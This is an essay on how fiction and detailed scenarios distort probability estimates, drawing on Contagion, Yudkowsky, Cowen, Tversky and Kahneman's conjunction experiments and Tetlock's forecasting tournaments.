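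Not every error in the film clearly favours drama. A fast virus is frightening, and a critic could call a fast vaccine dramatic because it brings relief, but the critic could have called a slow vaccine dramatic too. One error even makes the disaster smaller. A scientist in the film expects one person in 12 to catch the virus, but with an R0 of 2 and no precautions, a simple epidemic model predicts that about 80% of people would catch it. At a fatality rate of 25%, that would mean well over a billion deaths. A critic could reply that the story needs enough survivors to give the vaccine a purpose, but if drama can explain errors in both directions, it does not predict much.

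*Contagion* lasts under two hours and follows a few people through a whole pandemic, so it has to shorten the waiting. It shortens the time from infection to death, from the first case to a global emergency, from the discovery of the virus to a vaccine, and from the vaccine to recovery. The advisers knew about at least two of these errors. The running time could explain all four, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Still, a viewer who learned about pandemics from this film could easily expect too little time to prepare and too quick an end.

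### Matt Hancock and the vaccine order

Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, said in a radio interview on 3 February 2021 that *Contagion* had influenced his plans for vaccines. He said he had known that demand would be huge once a vaccine worked, but that he wouldn't call the film his "primary source of advice" (Grafton-Green, 2021, *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him to global vaccine*). According to an earlier report cited in ITV's *Covid* (2021), he had overruled advisers who wanted 30 million doses of the Oxford vaccine and ordered 100 million. At two doses each, the smaller order would have covered 15 million people and the larger one nearly every adult in the country.

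The evidence that the film made the difference is mostly Hancock's own account, which he gave after the order had turned out well. A former adviser in his department also told Sky News that Hancock kept referring to the end of the film. Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, was more suspicious and thought that praising the film let Hancock avoid drawing attention to failures outside his department. Nobody can know how many doses Hancock would have ordered if he had never seen the film.

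If his account is true, he used the film sensibly. He did not need to believe that a virus like the one in *Contagion* was likely, because countries would compete for a working vaccine whether the disease killed 1% or 25% of the people it infected. The film showed one of many possible futures with a vaccine shortage. Hancock also said that the film's row over who should be vaccinated first led Britain to set out its order of priority early. Britain started with care homes and people over 80 rather than copying the film's solution, a televised lottery of birthdays. Zilinskas had found the lottery very odd because in 2009 the CDC had given scarce flu vaccine first to the people most at risk.

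## Why a corrected story is still not a forecast

If Soderbergh and Burns had fixed everything the specialists complained about in *Contagion*, the virus would spread at a believable speed, the vaccine would take a year or more, and the film would show many officials in meetings. It would still show only one pandemic, with one virus and one death rate, and nobody could learn from it how likely such a pandemic is. Yudkowsky thinks every story has this problem, and he illustrates it with a parody in his 2007 essay on Read the Sequences.

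### The hero with a 30% sword

In a parody that attaches probabilities to a story's details, Bob Merkelthud creeps through the door of an alien spacecraft, glancing right and then left, or left and then right. He carries the only weapon that works against the Space Monsters: a titanium sword (30% probability), an iron crowbar (20%), a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge (45%), or one of several possibilities too minor to list (5%). There is a significant chance that Susan Wifflefoofer is there instead. Whoever it is takes two steps forward or one step back, and a roar breaks the silence of the black airlock, or the hum of the white one. Two invented scholars argue that something devours Merkelthud at this point, and the parody breaks off as a third starts to disagree.

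Nobody could follow such a story for long. The glances, the weapon, the hero, the steps and the airlock already give 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 versions, counting "something else" as a fourth weapon, and the next sentence has to make sense in all of them. If the hero strikes a monster, the writer must describe separate blows with a sword, a crowbar and a discus, and the reader must remember which blow belongs to which version. Readers would also find it hard to worry about someone who may not be there. So the writer has to choose one weapon, and even the most likely one, the discus, is probably wrong.

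Yudkowsky writes that characters can be ignorant, but their author can't say "I don't know". Merkelthud may wonder what is behind the next door, but the author has to decide before Merkelthud opens it. A forecaster can leave the question open, or assign a 5% probability to "something else".

A reader who replied to the Read the Sequences essay offered one exception, Mark Twain's "A Medieval Romance". Its heroine has lived as a man and is accused of fathering a child. She faces death whether or not she reveals her secret. Twain then admits that he doesn't know how to get her out, and stops. The joke depends on readers expecting an author to know. The story still isn't a forecast, because Twain gives no odds on her escape.

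A writer could also show several futures. Jorge Luis Borges imagined the extreme case in "The Garden of Forking Paths", a short story about a novel whose characters take every branch at every choice. In *Film Futures*, the film scholar David Bordwell (2007) compared four films that use the idea and found that they show far fewer futures. *Blind Chance* (1981) gives a medical student three lives, depending on what happens when he runs for a train. *Run Lola Run* (1998) shows three attempts by a woman to find 100,000 marks before her boyfriend robs a supermarket. *Sliding Doors* (1998) and *Too Many Ways to Be No. 1* (1997) have two futures each. The paths usually divide only once, and many of the same people appear in each. Bordwell thinks films keep to a few paths because we can easily imagine two or three alternative chains of events, but not 20 or 60.

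A story can show two or three futures without giving the probability of any of them. Bordwell argues that a film can hardly give its futures equal weight, because viewers see them one after another and tend to treat the last as the one that really happened. In *Run Lola Run*, Lola is shot in the first version, and her boyfriend is run over and killed in the second. In the third, they walk away together with the money. If the three were equally likely, the happy ending would have a probability of one in three, but it feels like the real one because it comes last. An author could print a table of probabilities after the last scene, but the forecast would then be in the table, and the story would only illustrate one row of it.

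### The likeliest path and the typical one

Imagine a writer with excellent judgment and no taste for drama. Her story has 12 steps, such as whether a government believes a warning or a factory delivers on time. Each step can go one of two ways, independently of the others, and she always chooses the likelier way, which has a probability of 80%. The probability that everything happens as she wrote it is 0.8^12, or about 7%. This table shows where the rest of the probability goes:

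| Steps that differ from her story | Number of such paths | Probability of each path | Probability of all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 12 | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 66 | 0.43% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 220 | 0.11% | 23.6% |
| 4 or more | 3,797 | Less than 0.03% | 20.5% |

Her story is the likeliest of the 4,096 possible paths, and at least four times as likely as any other, but it still has a 93% chance of being wrong somewhere. On average the future departs from it at 2.4 steps, and the chance that it departs at exactly two or three is about 52%. She has not favoured heroes, villains or happy endings, so there is no distortion of that sort to remove, and her story is probably wrong because it is only one of many possible paths.

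A biased coin is a starker example. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely run of 20 tosses is 20 heads, because heads is the better guess on every toss. That run has a probability of only 0.6^20, or about 0.004%, and on its own it would suggest that the coin never lands tails. A typical run has about 12 heads. Any particular run of 12 heads and 8 tails is about 26 times less likely than 20 heads, but there are 125,970 such runs, and their combined probability is about 18%.

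In the same way, a story in which every step takes its most likely turn contains no surprises, although one step in five goes the unlikely way. The writer could make the story more typical by adding two surprises, but she would have to choose which two steps to change, and there are 66 ways to do that. Her new story would have a probability of 0.43%, a sixteenth of the original's. It would better reflect how often surprises happen, but it would be even less likely to come true.

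The 7% figure assumes that the steps are independent, but real events are often linked. A government that believes the warning, for example, is also more likely to order its vaccines on time. If all 12 steps always went right or wrong together, the whole path would be 80% likely, which is the most that the conjunction rule allows. How much less likely a real plot is than its least likely step therefore depends on how closely its events are linked. But a plot that contains even one improbable event is improbable however closely its events are linked, and most films have many more than 12 steps.

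### Discounting the dramatic futures

Bostrom's advice to shift probability from dramatic futures to boring ones tells people which way to move but not how far. In the earlier invented example, a viewer's films showed 50 repelled invasions for every sudden extinction. She guesses that the selection ratio is 50, divides by it, and gets odds of 1:1. If the true ratio is 500, the odds should be 1:10. Her correction reduces her error from a factor of 500 to a factor of ten, which is still large.

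Even if she knows the direction of the bias, correcting for it can make her estimate worse. If the true ratio is only 5, the right odds are 10:1. Her original odds of 50:1 were five times too high, but dividing them by 50 gives 1:1, which is ten times too low. This correction makes her estimate worse whenever the true ratio is below about 7.

Bostrom does not suggest a ratio. He writes only that if we think there is such a bias, we "may upon reflection want to" adjust. He later says it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he calls this his subjective opinion and does not say how much of it, if any, comes from good-story bias.

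He also notes that recent studies had found people's estimates of ordinary risks more rational than older studies had, and he wonders in a footnote whether the public had learned from the earlier results and adjusted. If viewers have already learned to distrust disaster films in the same way, someone who applies Bostrom's correction may be correcting the same error twice.

### Reversing the sympathies

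In his post *Overcoming Fiction*, Hanson suggests ways to counter the tricks storytellers use to lead us to the conclusions they want, such as giving one side the beauty and the wit. He suggests preferring apparently true stories, such as biographies and news reports, because people can check them. He also proposes what he calls bias-reversed films, which would show the same events as a famous film but use the tricks to support a very different conclusion. He would like to see *It's a Wonderful Life* from the point of view of Mr. Potter, its grasping banker, or a version of *E.T.* in which the lovable alien is scouting for an invasion. A commenter on the post adds that ordinary variations on a story aren't enough, and asks how many of the perhaps thousands of versions of *Romeo and Juliet* take the parents' side.

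A film like this could help us notice how much the camera and the casting had influenced us, but it would do little to improve a forecast. If it shows the same events as the old film, its story is exactly as probable. Mr. Potter's version might change our opinion of the banker without changing the chance that a small savings business nearly fails.

The new *E.T.* would change the events as well as the sympathies. People who saw both versions would know one story about a friendly alien in a Californian suburb and one about a hostile alien in the same suburb, and some might conclude that friendly and hostile visitors are equally likely. Both films would leave out the possibility that no aliens come. However, Hanson wanted to stop fiction from influencing beliefs in general and did not offer his films as forecasts.

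### Asking whether a prediction is exciting

The post *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, which compared *Contagion* with COVID-19, ends with a test for other people's predictions. It consists of three questions:

1. Could the prediction be the plot of a successful book or film?
2. If it came true, would you say you were living in interesting times?
3. Does it promise events within the next three or four decades, as opposed to the distant future?

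The last question is included because people want to see exciting things for themselves. The post suggests that far fewer people would work on AI safety if they knew for certain that artificial general intelligence would not arrive before 2150. Anyone who answers yes to all three questions should be "a little more skeptical" of the prediction.

Such a mild verdict is hard to object to, but it is difficult to use because the post gives no figures for how often true and false predictions get three yeses. Suppose that 20% of true predictions and 40% of false ones get them. Three yeses would then halve the odds, and a prediction we had thought 20% likely would fall to 11%. If the shares were 38% and 40%, it would fall only to 19%. A forecast made in 2010 that a new virus would close schools around the world within 40 years would have got three yeses and come true within ten.

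The test also does not address the problem of the single path, because it does not measure how specific a prediction is. One could predict that exactly 9,412,306,118 people will be alive on 1 January 2150. Nobody would make a film about this, it would not make the times interesting, and it concerns the distant future, so all three answers are no. Yet the prediction is almost certainly false because it is so specific. The post's idea is more useful in its recommendation that people who write predictions ask themselves whether they are trying to tell a good story.

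### Adding realism

The makers of *Contagion* tried the most natural correction, replacing unlikely details with likely ones. This makes a story more probable. If expert advice raised the probability of each of the 12 steps in the earlier example from 80% to 90%, the probability of the whole story would rise from 7% to 28%.

But advisers who correct details also tend to supply new ones. If they added 12 more steps, each also 90% likely, the probability of the whole story would fall to 8%, almost where it started. Audiences would probably find the longer version more convincing, even though it is less likely to happen. Experiments with forecasters suggest that added detail can make a scenario sound more plausible.

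Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* recommends treating each detail as a penalty on a story's probability. He measures the penalty in bits, where each bit halves the probability. In his example, a claim that might or might not be true carries a penalty of one bit, and a very unlikely claim carries four. Someone who asserts both should add the penalties and get five bits, a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. He thinks people instead average the two, so that the plausible claim makes up for the implausible one. That would give 2.5 bits, or about 18%.

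He wants readers to consider each detail of a prediction separately and ask how anybody could know it. If a futurist describes a war fought with nanotechnology that begins when China rejects a treaty, we should ask how he knows it will be China. A forecaster who doesn't know could delete the name, which would make the claim more probable. A screenwriter would find that harder, because a scene in which an ambassador walks out of the talks needs a country for the ambassador to represent.

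### Films are not a sample

Dividing by a selection ratio works for newspapers because the events they report actually happened. If a paper reports half of all murders and one in a thousand deaths from disease, a reader can compare its coverage with the official register of deaths, find that murders are 500 times more likely to be reported, and correct for it.

Invasion films don't record real invasions, so their selection ratio has to be worked out from the true odds of an invasion, and anyone who knew those odds would no longer need the films. Similarly, a studio that wanted its endings to match the real frequencies of victory and defeat would first have to get those frequencies from a forecaster. Its audience would then learn nothing about the odds that the forecaster didn't already know.

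The difference is easy to miss, because we generalise from films much as we generalise from experience. A person who has seen three zebras expects the fourth to resemble them, and Yudkowsky thinks people do the same with the Borg, the cold, mechanical villains of *Star Trek* whose brains are connected to computers. When someone mentions connecting brains to computers, people wonder whether the future will contain Borg, and don't ask how anyone knows that such a connection would make people less kind. The Borg are fictional, so unlike the zebras they aren't evidence of what real cases are like.

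Possible futures can actually be sampled, and another reply to the Read the Sequences essay describes how this works in the board game Go. A computer judges a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting how many it wins. Each game is a single path, like a story, and gives very little evidence on its own, so the estimate comes from the count. Weather forecasters do something similar when they run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count the runs in which it rains.

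The reader who mentioned Go did not think science fiction novels were a good way to sample the future. Writers don't draw their plots at random from a model of the world, and publishers choose which novels to print. Another reader said that science fiction writers take their ideas largely from other science fiction. If so, a hundred novels about robot rebellions are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent predictions would be.

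### A story that stands for many futures

Most people who take *Contagion* seriously treat it as an example of a class of similar futures. Few expect a businesswoman to catch the next virus in a casino in Macau. A class can be much more probable than any of its members, and an Alignment Forum entry, also called *Burdensome Details*, explains why. When a person makes no claim about a detail, it "can be summed over", meaning she can add up the probabilities of all its possible versions.

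This makes a large difference to the 12-step story. If readers care about only three steps, the probability that those three go as written is 0.8^3, or 51%. If they claim only that at least nine of the 12 will go as written, without saying which nine, the probability is 79%. The 7% figure applies only to the claim that all 12 steps will go as written.

However, a reader cannot tell from the story which class of events it stands for. COVID-19 belongs with *Contagion* if the class is pandemics caused by a virus new to humans, or pandemics in which countries compete for a vaccine, but not if it is diseases that kill a quarter of the people they infect. Yudkowsky warns that once a bundle of details and doubtful assumptions has a short label, people mistake it for a single claim. Someone who says that "something like *Contagion*" is likely could mean any of these classes, and their probabilities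 differ enormously. She has a forecast only after choosing one class and estimating its probability, neither of which she can get from the film.

In *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*, a January 2010 reply to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai argues that fiction can provide insight even when it provides little evidence. By insight he mainly means a possibility that someone had never considered but that deserves more than a negligible probability. A perfect reasoner would not need such insight because she would already have thought of everything, but ordinary people miss possibilities. A planner who leaves pandemics off her list of possible disasters is in effect giving them a probability of zero, and a film can help her by prompting her to add them.

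A reader objected that, in a sane world, we would find possibilities by asking directly what could happen rather than what would make an entertaining story. The objection seems right about the best method, but a possibility is worth considering wherever it comes from. The greater danger is that good-story bias will give a list built from films too many battles and plagues and too few slow failures.

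### The novel as a model

In *Is a Novel a Model?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2005) makes a more ambitious defence of fiction. He uses "model" to mean a set of assumptions and a mechanism that leads from them to a result. He accepts that novels are not data, since the events in them did not happen, but argues that some science fiction works much like an economic model. The author describes a world with certain new technologies and works out how that world would settle down. Then she disturbs it with another invention or an alien invasion and traces the effects.

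Cowen compares most other novels to simulations. To run a simulation, an economist gives particular values to the quantities in a model and sees what follows. Marcel Proust could likewise start from a general belief that people crave status and recognition, and work out how they would act on that craving in French high society at the time of the Dreyfus affair. Readers can then test the belief, which becomes more plausible if the characters seem true to life. Cowen points out that there are many more possible stories than true ones, so novelists can explore far more possibilities than history contains.

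Cowen acknowledges that if readers find the characters in a novel by Jean-Paul Sartre unconvincing, the fault may lie with Sartre's philosophy or only with his dialogue. He also notes that readers choose books that suit their politics and judge plausibility largely by introspection. Introspection may work for jealousy or self-deception, but it is a poor guide to how the actions of millions of people combine. Cowen thinks many literary utopias are wrong about that, and he advises against reading a novel to find out how the labour market works. Pandemics, wars and new technologies are more like the labour market than like jealousy, because they also depend on the combined actions of many people.

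Even a good model shows only what would follow from its assumptions. Economists can at least inspect those assumptions and judge how often they hold. For example, one famous model shows that people may buy more of something when its price rises, but only if it is a necessity that takes up a large part of their budget. Cowen says it is harder to extract such conditions from a novel. He adds in a footnote that a novel has no error term, the part of a statistical model that allows for results to scatter around the prediction. Although Cowen is defending novels, this point is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about probability distributions.

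A forecast needs both the consequences of a story's assumptions and the chance that those assumptions come true. Suppose, using invented figures, that a health minister watches *Contagion* and concludes that 90% of severe pandemics would lead to a struggle over vaccines, and that epidemiologists give a 20% chance of a severe pandemic in the next ten years. The chance of a severe pandemic followed by a struggle is then 18%. The film may have helped the minister estimate the 90%, but the 20% had to come from the epidemiologists.

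### What an author's choice is evidence of

A commenter on the post *Learning from counterfactuals* argues that we could treat fictional evidence just like real evidence, as long as we don't mix up what it refers to. Yudkowsky describes how easily he made this mistake himself. Someone in a discussion said that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think connecting brains to computers would increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced of the time travellers in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that he was arguing about the medical condition of a fictional character.

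He decided he could properly say only that Vinge chose to depict Tunç as crippled, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's own best forecast. That choice is a fact about the real world and deserves some weight. Cowen agrees that a novel may be "true data" about its author's mind.

The weight is probably small. Suppose there was a 60% chance that Vinge would write a weak Tunç if he thought such connections would achieve little, and still a 50% chance if he thought they would achieve a great deal, because an almost all-powerful character would spoil the plot. With these invented figures, Tunç's weakness multiplies the odds that Vinge expected little by only 1.2. A reader who was undecided about his opinion would move from 50% to about 55%. Vinge could also be wrong. If his opinions on such questions are right 70% of the time, and the reader was also undecided about the technology,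 Tunç's weakness should raise her probability that it will achieve little from 50% to about 52%.

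## Forecasters who were given detailed scenarios

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Most were professional analysts who worked for companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their jobs. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) used the congress to test whether such people would think an outcome more probable when it came with a cause. Their scenarios were one sentence long. Neither these scenarios nor those in later experiments on forecasters were entertainment, so this research tests how detail affects estimates, not how films do.

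### A break in relations, with and without an invasion

One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the likelihood of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with the same suspension of relations. Poland was under martial law at the time, so an invasion was not hard to imagine. No forecaster saw both statements. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

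The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Using a geometric mean reduces the effect of a few high answers. The geometric mean of 0.1% and 10%, for example, is 1%, while the ordinary average is about 5%. If the wording had made no difference, a gap this large would have appeared in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

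By the conjunction rule, a break can't be less probable than an invasion and a break together. To make the two averages consistent, we would have to multiply the first by at least 3.4 or divide the second by at least that much. The real inconsistency is probably larger, because a break could have had other causes. If half of the possible breaks involved no invasion of Poland, the first estimate would have to be almost seven times as high to be consistent with the second.

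The forecasters also judged a fall in American oil consumption, with or without a rise in prices. Three months earlier, students at the University of British Columbia had judged a flood in the same way:

| Outcome | Added cause | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome with its cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US-Soviet relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 115 forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
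| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | The same forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The short statement about the flood covers floods anywhere in North America, whatever their cause, while the longer one covers only those caused by an earthquake in California. The students still gave the longer one a higher probability. The gap was proportionally smallest for the flood and also fairly small for oil. Tversky and Kahneman guess that a large fall in oil consumption makes people think of a price rise even if the statement doesn't mention one.

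### Why a cause makes an outcome feel likelier

The probability of the invasion scenario is a product:

p(invasion and break) = p(invasion) × p(break, given an invasion)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an invasion has a probability of 1% and that a break would follow 20% of invasions. The probability of an invasion followed by a break is then 0.2%. If all other causes of a break add 0.1 percentage points, the total probability of a break is 0.3%.

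Tversky and Kahneman think people find the 20% chance of a break after an invasion the most natural part to judge, because they only have to imagine what Washington would do once the tanks had crossed the border. The 20% then acts as an anchor, like the number on the wheel of fortune, and raises their estimate for the whole scenario, while they give too little attention to the 1% chance of the invasion. A forecaster who reads only about a break in relations has no such number to start from and must think of her own reasons for a break.

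The detail has to explain something to have much effect. In another of their experiments, students read about a man picked at random from a health survey and said whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second answer breaks the conjunction rule, but 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% chose the second answer.

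Adding a motive has the same effect as adding a cause. Students read a list of possible findings from a police investigation into a secretive businessman with a smuggling conviction, and ranked them by probability. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When other students read that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Adding the motive should not make the killing more probable, because it only rules out other explanations, such as a quarrel or self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the estimate when it has much the same qualities a screenwriter would want in a plot twist: it is reasonable, fairly likely, and not the first thing to come to mind.

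They write that an invasion followed by a diplomatic crisis "makes a better story" than a diplomatic crisis alone. This is the closest experimental support so far for good-story bias, but "better" has a narrower meaning here than it does for Bostrom. The invasion improves the story by explaining the crisis. It adds no heroes or happy ending, so a dull outcome with a convincing cause should benefit just as much. A slow famine, for example, might seem more likely when accompanied by a good account of how the wheat failed.

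The experiment also doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. The people who read about the invasion may have given too high a figure, or the people who read only about the break may have given too low a figure because they forgot that an invasion could cause a break. In that case the scenario helped its readers in the way Wei Dai described, by bringing up a possibility they would otherwise have missed. Neither the invasion nor the break happened in 1983, but we would expect that whether the right figure was 0.14% or 0.47%.

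### What the forecasters thought they were judging

Some critics think that people in these experiments make no mistake, or a different one, because they understand the question differently from the experimenters. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible". An unexplained break in relations is less plausible than one with a reason, so someone rating plausibility could sensibly rate the longer statement higher.

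Another possible misreading depends on seeing both statements together. In the best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Someone who sees both statements might take the second to mean that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist, and on that reading most students were right.

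The Istanbul experiment avoids this problem. The forecasters who judged the break alone had never seen the statement about Poland, so they had no reason to take "a break" to mean "a break without an invasion". The misreading seems to be rare even among people who see both statements. When doctors in one study ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% of the rankings broke the rule. Tversky and Kahneman then asked 62 of the doctors whether they had assumed that each symptom was the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

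Separating the two statements doesn't answer Hertwig and Gigerenzer, because people can rate plausibility just as easily with one statement as with two. Their reading is less convincing for the people in Istanbul, who worked with forecasts professionally and gave answers such as 0.1% or 0.5%. Tversky and Kahneman also left out the word "probability" when they asked students to bet on rolls of a coloured die, and most still picked the worse sequence. When students were offered a $10 bet on the Linda problem, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, well below the 85% who did so when asked about probability. The wording may therefore account for part of the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the drop to the bet, which makes people think about when one choice would pay and the other wouldn't.

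A third possibility is that people judge a conditional probability. They read "an invasion and a break" but estimate how likely a break would be if there were an invasion. Using separate groups doesn't rule this out either, and the mistake could matter even if few people made it.

Suppose a quarter of the second group misread the statement in this way and answered 25%, while the rest answered 0.14%, like the first group. The geometric mean would then be about 0.5%, slightly above the 0.47% the forecasters gave. If all of them had misread it, the mean should have been far higher, unless they thought Washington would hardly react to an invasion.

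Tversky and Kahneman tested this reading on students with another heart attack question. The students estimated what percentage of men in a survey were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Those whose answers broke the conjunction rule gave 45% on average. A separate group estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and gave 59% on average. If the first group had been answering the second group's question, the two averages should have been about the same. The result fits anchoring better, but it comes from students answering a health question, so it can't rule out that a few forecasters in Istanbul misread theirs. Such a misreading would still matter, because a forecaster who answers the conditional question gives too high a figure for the scenario, and a planner who relies on that figure will plan around the wrong probability.

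Outside a laboratory, people rarely see the plain outcome next to the detailed version, and training in statistics helps much less when they see only one. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% broke the rule when they rated both statements about Linda, compared with 82% of students without that training. But when each person judged only one statement, those who knew a lot of statistics did no better than those who knew none. Someone who hears only about the invasion of Poland has nothing to remind her that a break in relations must be at least as likely.

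### Many futures for Canada

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. One reason is that scenarios make plans seem more likely to succeed than they are. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which makes a coherent story. It can fail in many ways, each unlikely, so no single story of failure is convincing even if failure is as probable as success.

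An obvious remedy is to tell several stories, including some in which the plan fails. Consultants sell this technique to businesses and claim that it reduces overconfidence. They ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and to write a full story for each. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the technique on political experts and reported the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

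Most of the book compares two kinds of expert. Hedgehogs apply one big theory to everything, while foxes use many ideas and are more willing to admit mistakes. Foxes generally made better forecasts. Collins's summary, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, attributes this partly to their willingness to learn. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their opinions by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

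The foxes' success did not extend to the scenario exercises, which the economist Bryan Caplan described for Econlib (2006). Tetlock had his experts imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and their totals for Canada averaged 158%.

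In Tetlock's explanation, the expert starts with the vague idea that Canada might break up and then works through more specific cases: Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario, and Alberta flirts with the United States. Each case is vivid and has a plausible plot, and it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Each forecaster in Istanbul judged one version of an outcome, while Tetlock's experts judged all the outcomes. Even so, the experts seem to have considered each outcome with its own story in mind and forgotten that raising one probability means lowering another.

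The obvious repair is to scale the probabilities down until they add up to 100%. In this example, only the total of 158% comes from Tetlock's experts:

| Outcome | Before the exercise | After it | After scaling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays whole | 75% | 75% | 47.5% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 20% | 45% | 28.5% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 5% | 38% | 24% |
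| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The probabilities in the last column add up to 100%, but the expert now thinks Canada is more likely to lose Quebec than to stay whole, even though she has learned nothing new about Canada. The outcomes with the most interesting stories gained the most, and dividing every probability by the same number doesn't change their gain relative to the others.

Tetlock's experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. The foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the worst affected. Hedgehogs scoffed at the strange hypothetical cases, and this dogmatism protected them. Specialists may also convince themselves more easily, because they know enough to fill in every step of a story, such as which province would move next and why. Caplan concludes that it isn't very hard to make people too open-minded.

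The finding about totals is more secure than the finding about accuracy, because probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada. The loss of accuracy depends on actual outcomes, and Tetlock used only two countries. In October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected a move towards independence by about one percentage point. If a few more had voted the other way, the experts who had raised their probabilities for a break-up might have looked wise. Caplan also gives no figure for how much accuracy fell.

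### Training in scenarios and training in probability

Tetlock later helped run a much larger test of forecasting methods. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments. Five university teams competed, including Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Its forecasters were volunteers and not necessarily professionals, though all had at least a bachelor's degree. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could change their answers until a question closed.

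In the first year the team randomly assigned its forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the two courses, which each took about 45 minutes. Scenario training encouraged people to think of new futures, take more possibilities seriously and draw decision trees. It also warned them not to predict too much change, and not to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. Probability training told people to find a set of similar cases (a comparison class) and check how often the event had happened in it. It also recommended averaging estimates from polls, models and experts, and warned against overconfidence.

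The team measured accuracy with the Brier score. This is the sum of the squared differences between the forecaster's probability for each possible outcome and the result, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The invented expert on Canada would have scored about 0.1 before her exercise and 0.41 after it, since Canada stayed whole. Scaling her probabilities down to add up to 100% would still have left her at 0.41.

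Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed forecasters who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions. In the first year, the 152 untrained forecasters averaged a score of 0.42, where lower is better. The 119 with probability training and the 113 with scenario training both averaged 0.38, with no detectable difference between the two courses. The improvement is real but modest. On a question with two outcomes, a forecaster who always gives 54% to the one that later happens scores 0.42, and one who always gives it 56% scores slightly more than 0.38.

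Mellers and colleagues studied the same year but included people who worked in teams and people who could see the crowd's forecasts. In this larger sample, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. A gap as large as the one between the two courses would arise by chance about one time in 40. The smaller sample could easily have missed it. They also compared scores at different stages of a question, using questions that stayed open for at least a month:

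| Forecasters | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw the crowd's forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
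| | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Averaged over the three ways of working, scenario training improved the score by 0.04 in the first week and by less than 0.01 after that. Probability training improved it by almost 0.06 in the first week and by 0.04 in both later periods. Imagining different futures may help most at the start, before much news has come in. But the differences are small, and some of this pattern could be luck.

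The results also give some support to the consultants' claim about overconfidence. Untrained forecasters were more overconfident than those who had taken either course, although every group was still overconfident.

### Whether more stories help

Scenario training improved the volunteers' forecasts, but Tetlock's scenario exercises made the experts' forecasts worse. The most likely explanation is that the training guarded against the experts' error. According to Chang and colleagues, its first step was to apply the rule that probabilities must add up to 1. Nobody tested the stories and the rule separately, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from imagining futures. The team combined the two courses from the second year onwards and never repeated the comparison.

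Adding more stories therefore doesn't solve the problem with a single story. They can reveal possibilities that a forecaster had overlooked, but she still has to divide 100% among them and all the outcomes that nobody has written about. If she isn't required to make her probabilities total 100%, she may assign too much to each story. Even if she is, a handful of scenarios covers few of the possible paths and doesn't show how often each kind of outcome occurs, which she needs to know to make a forecast.

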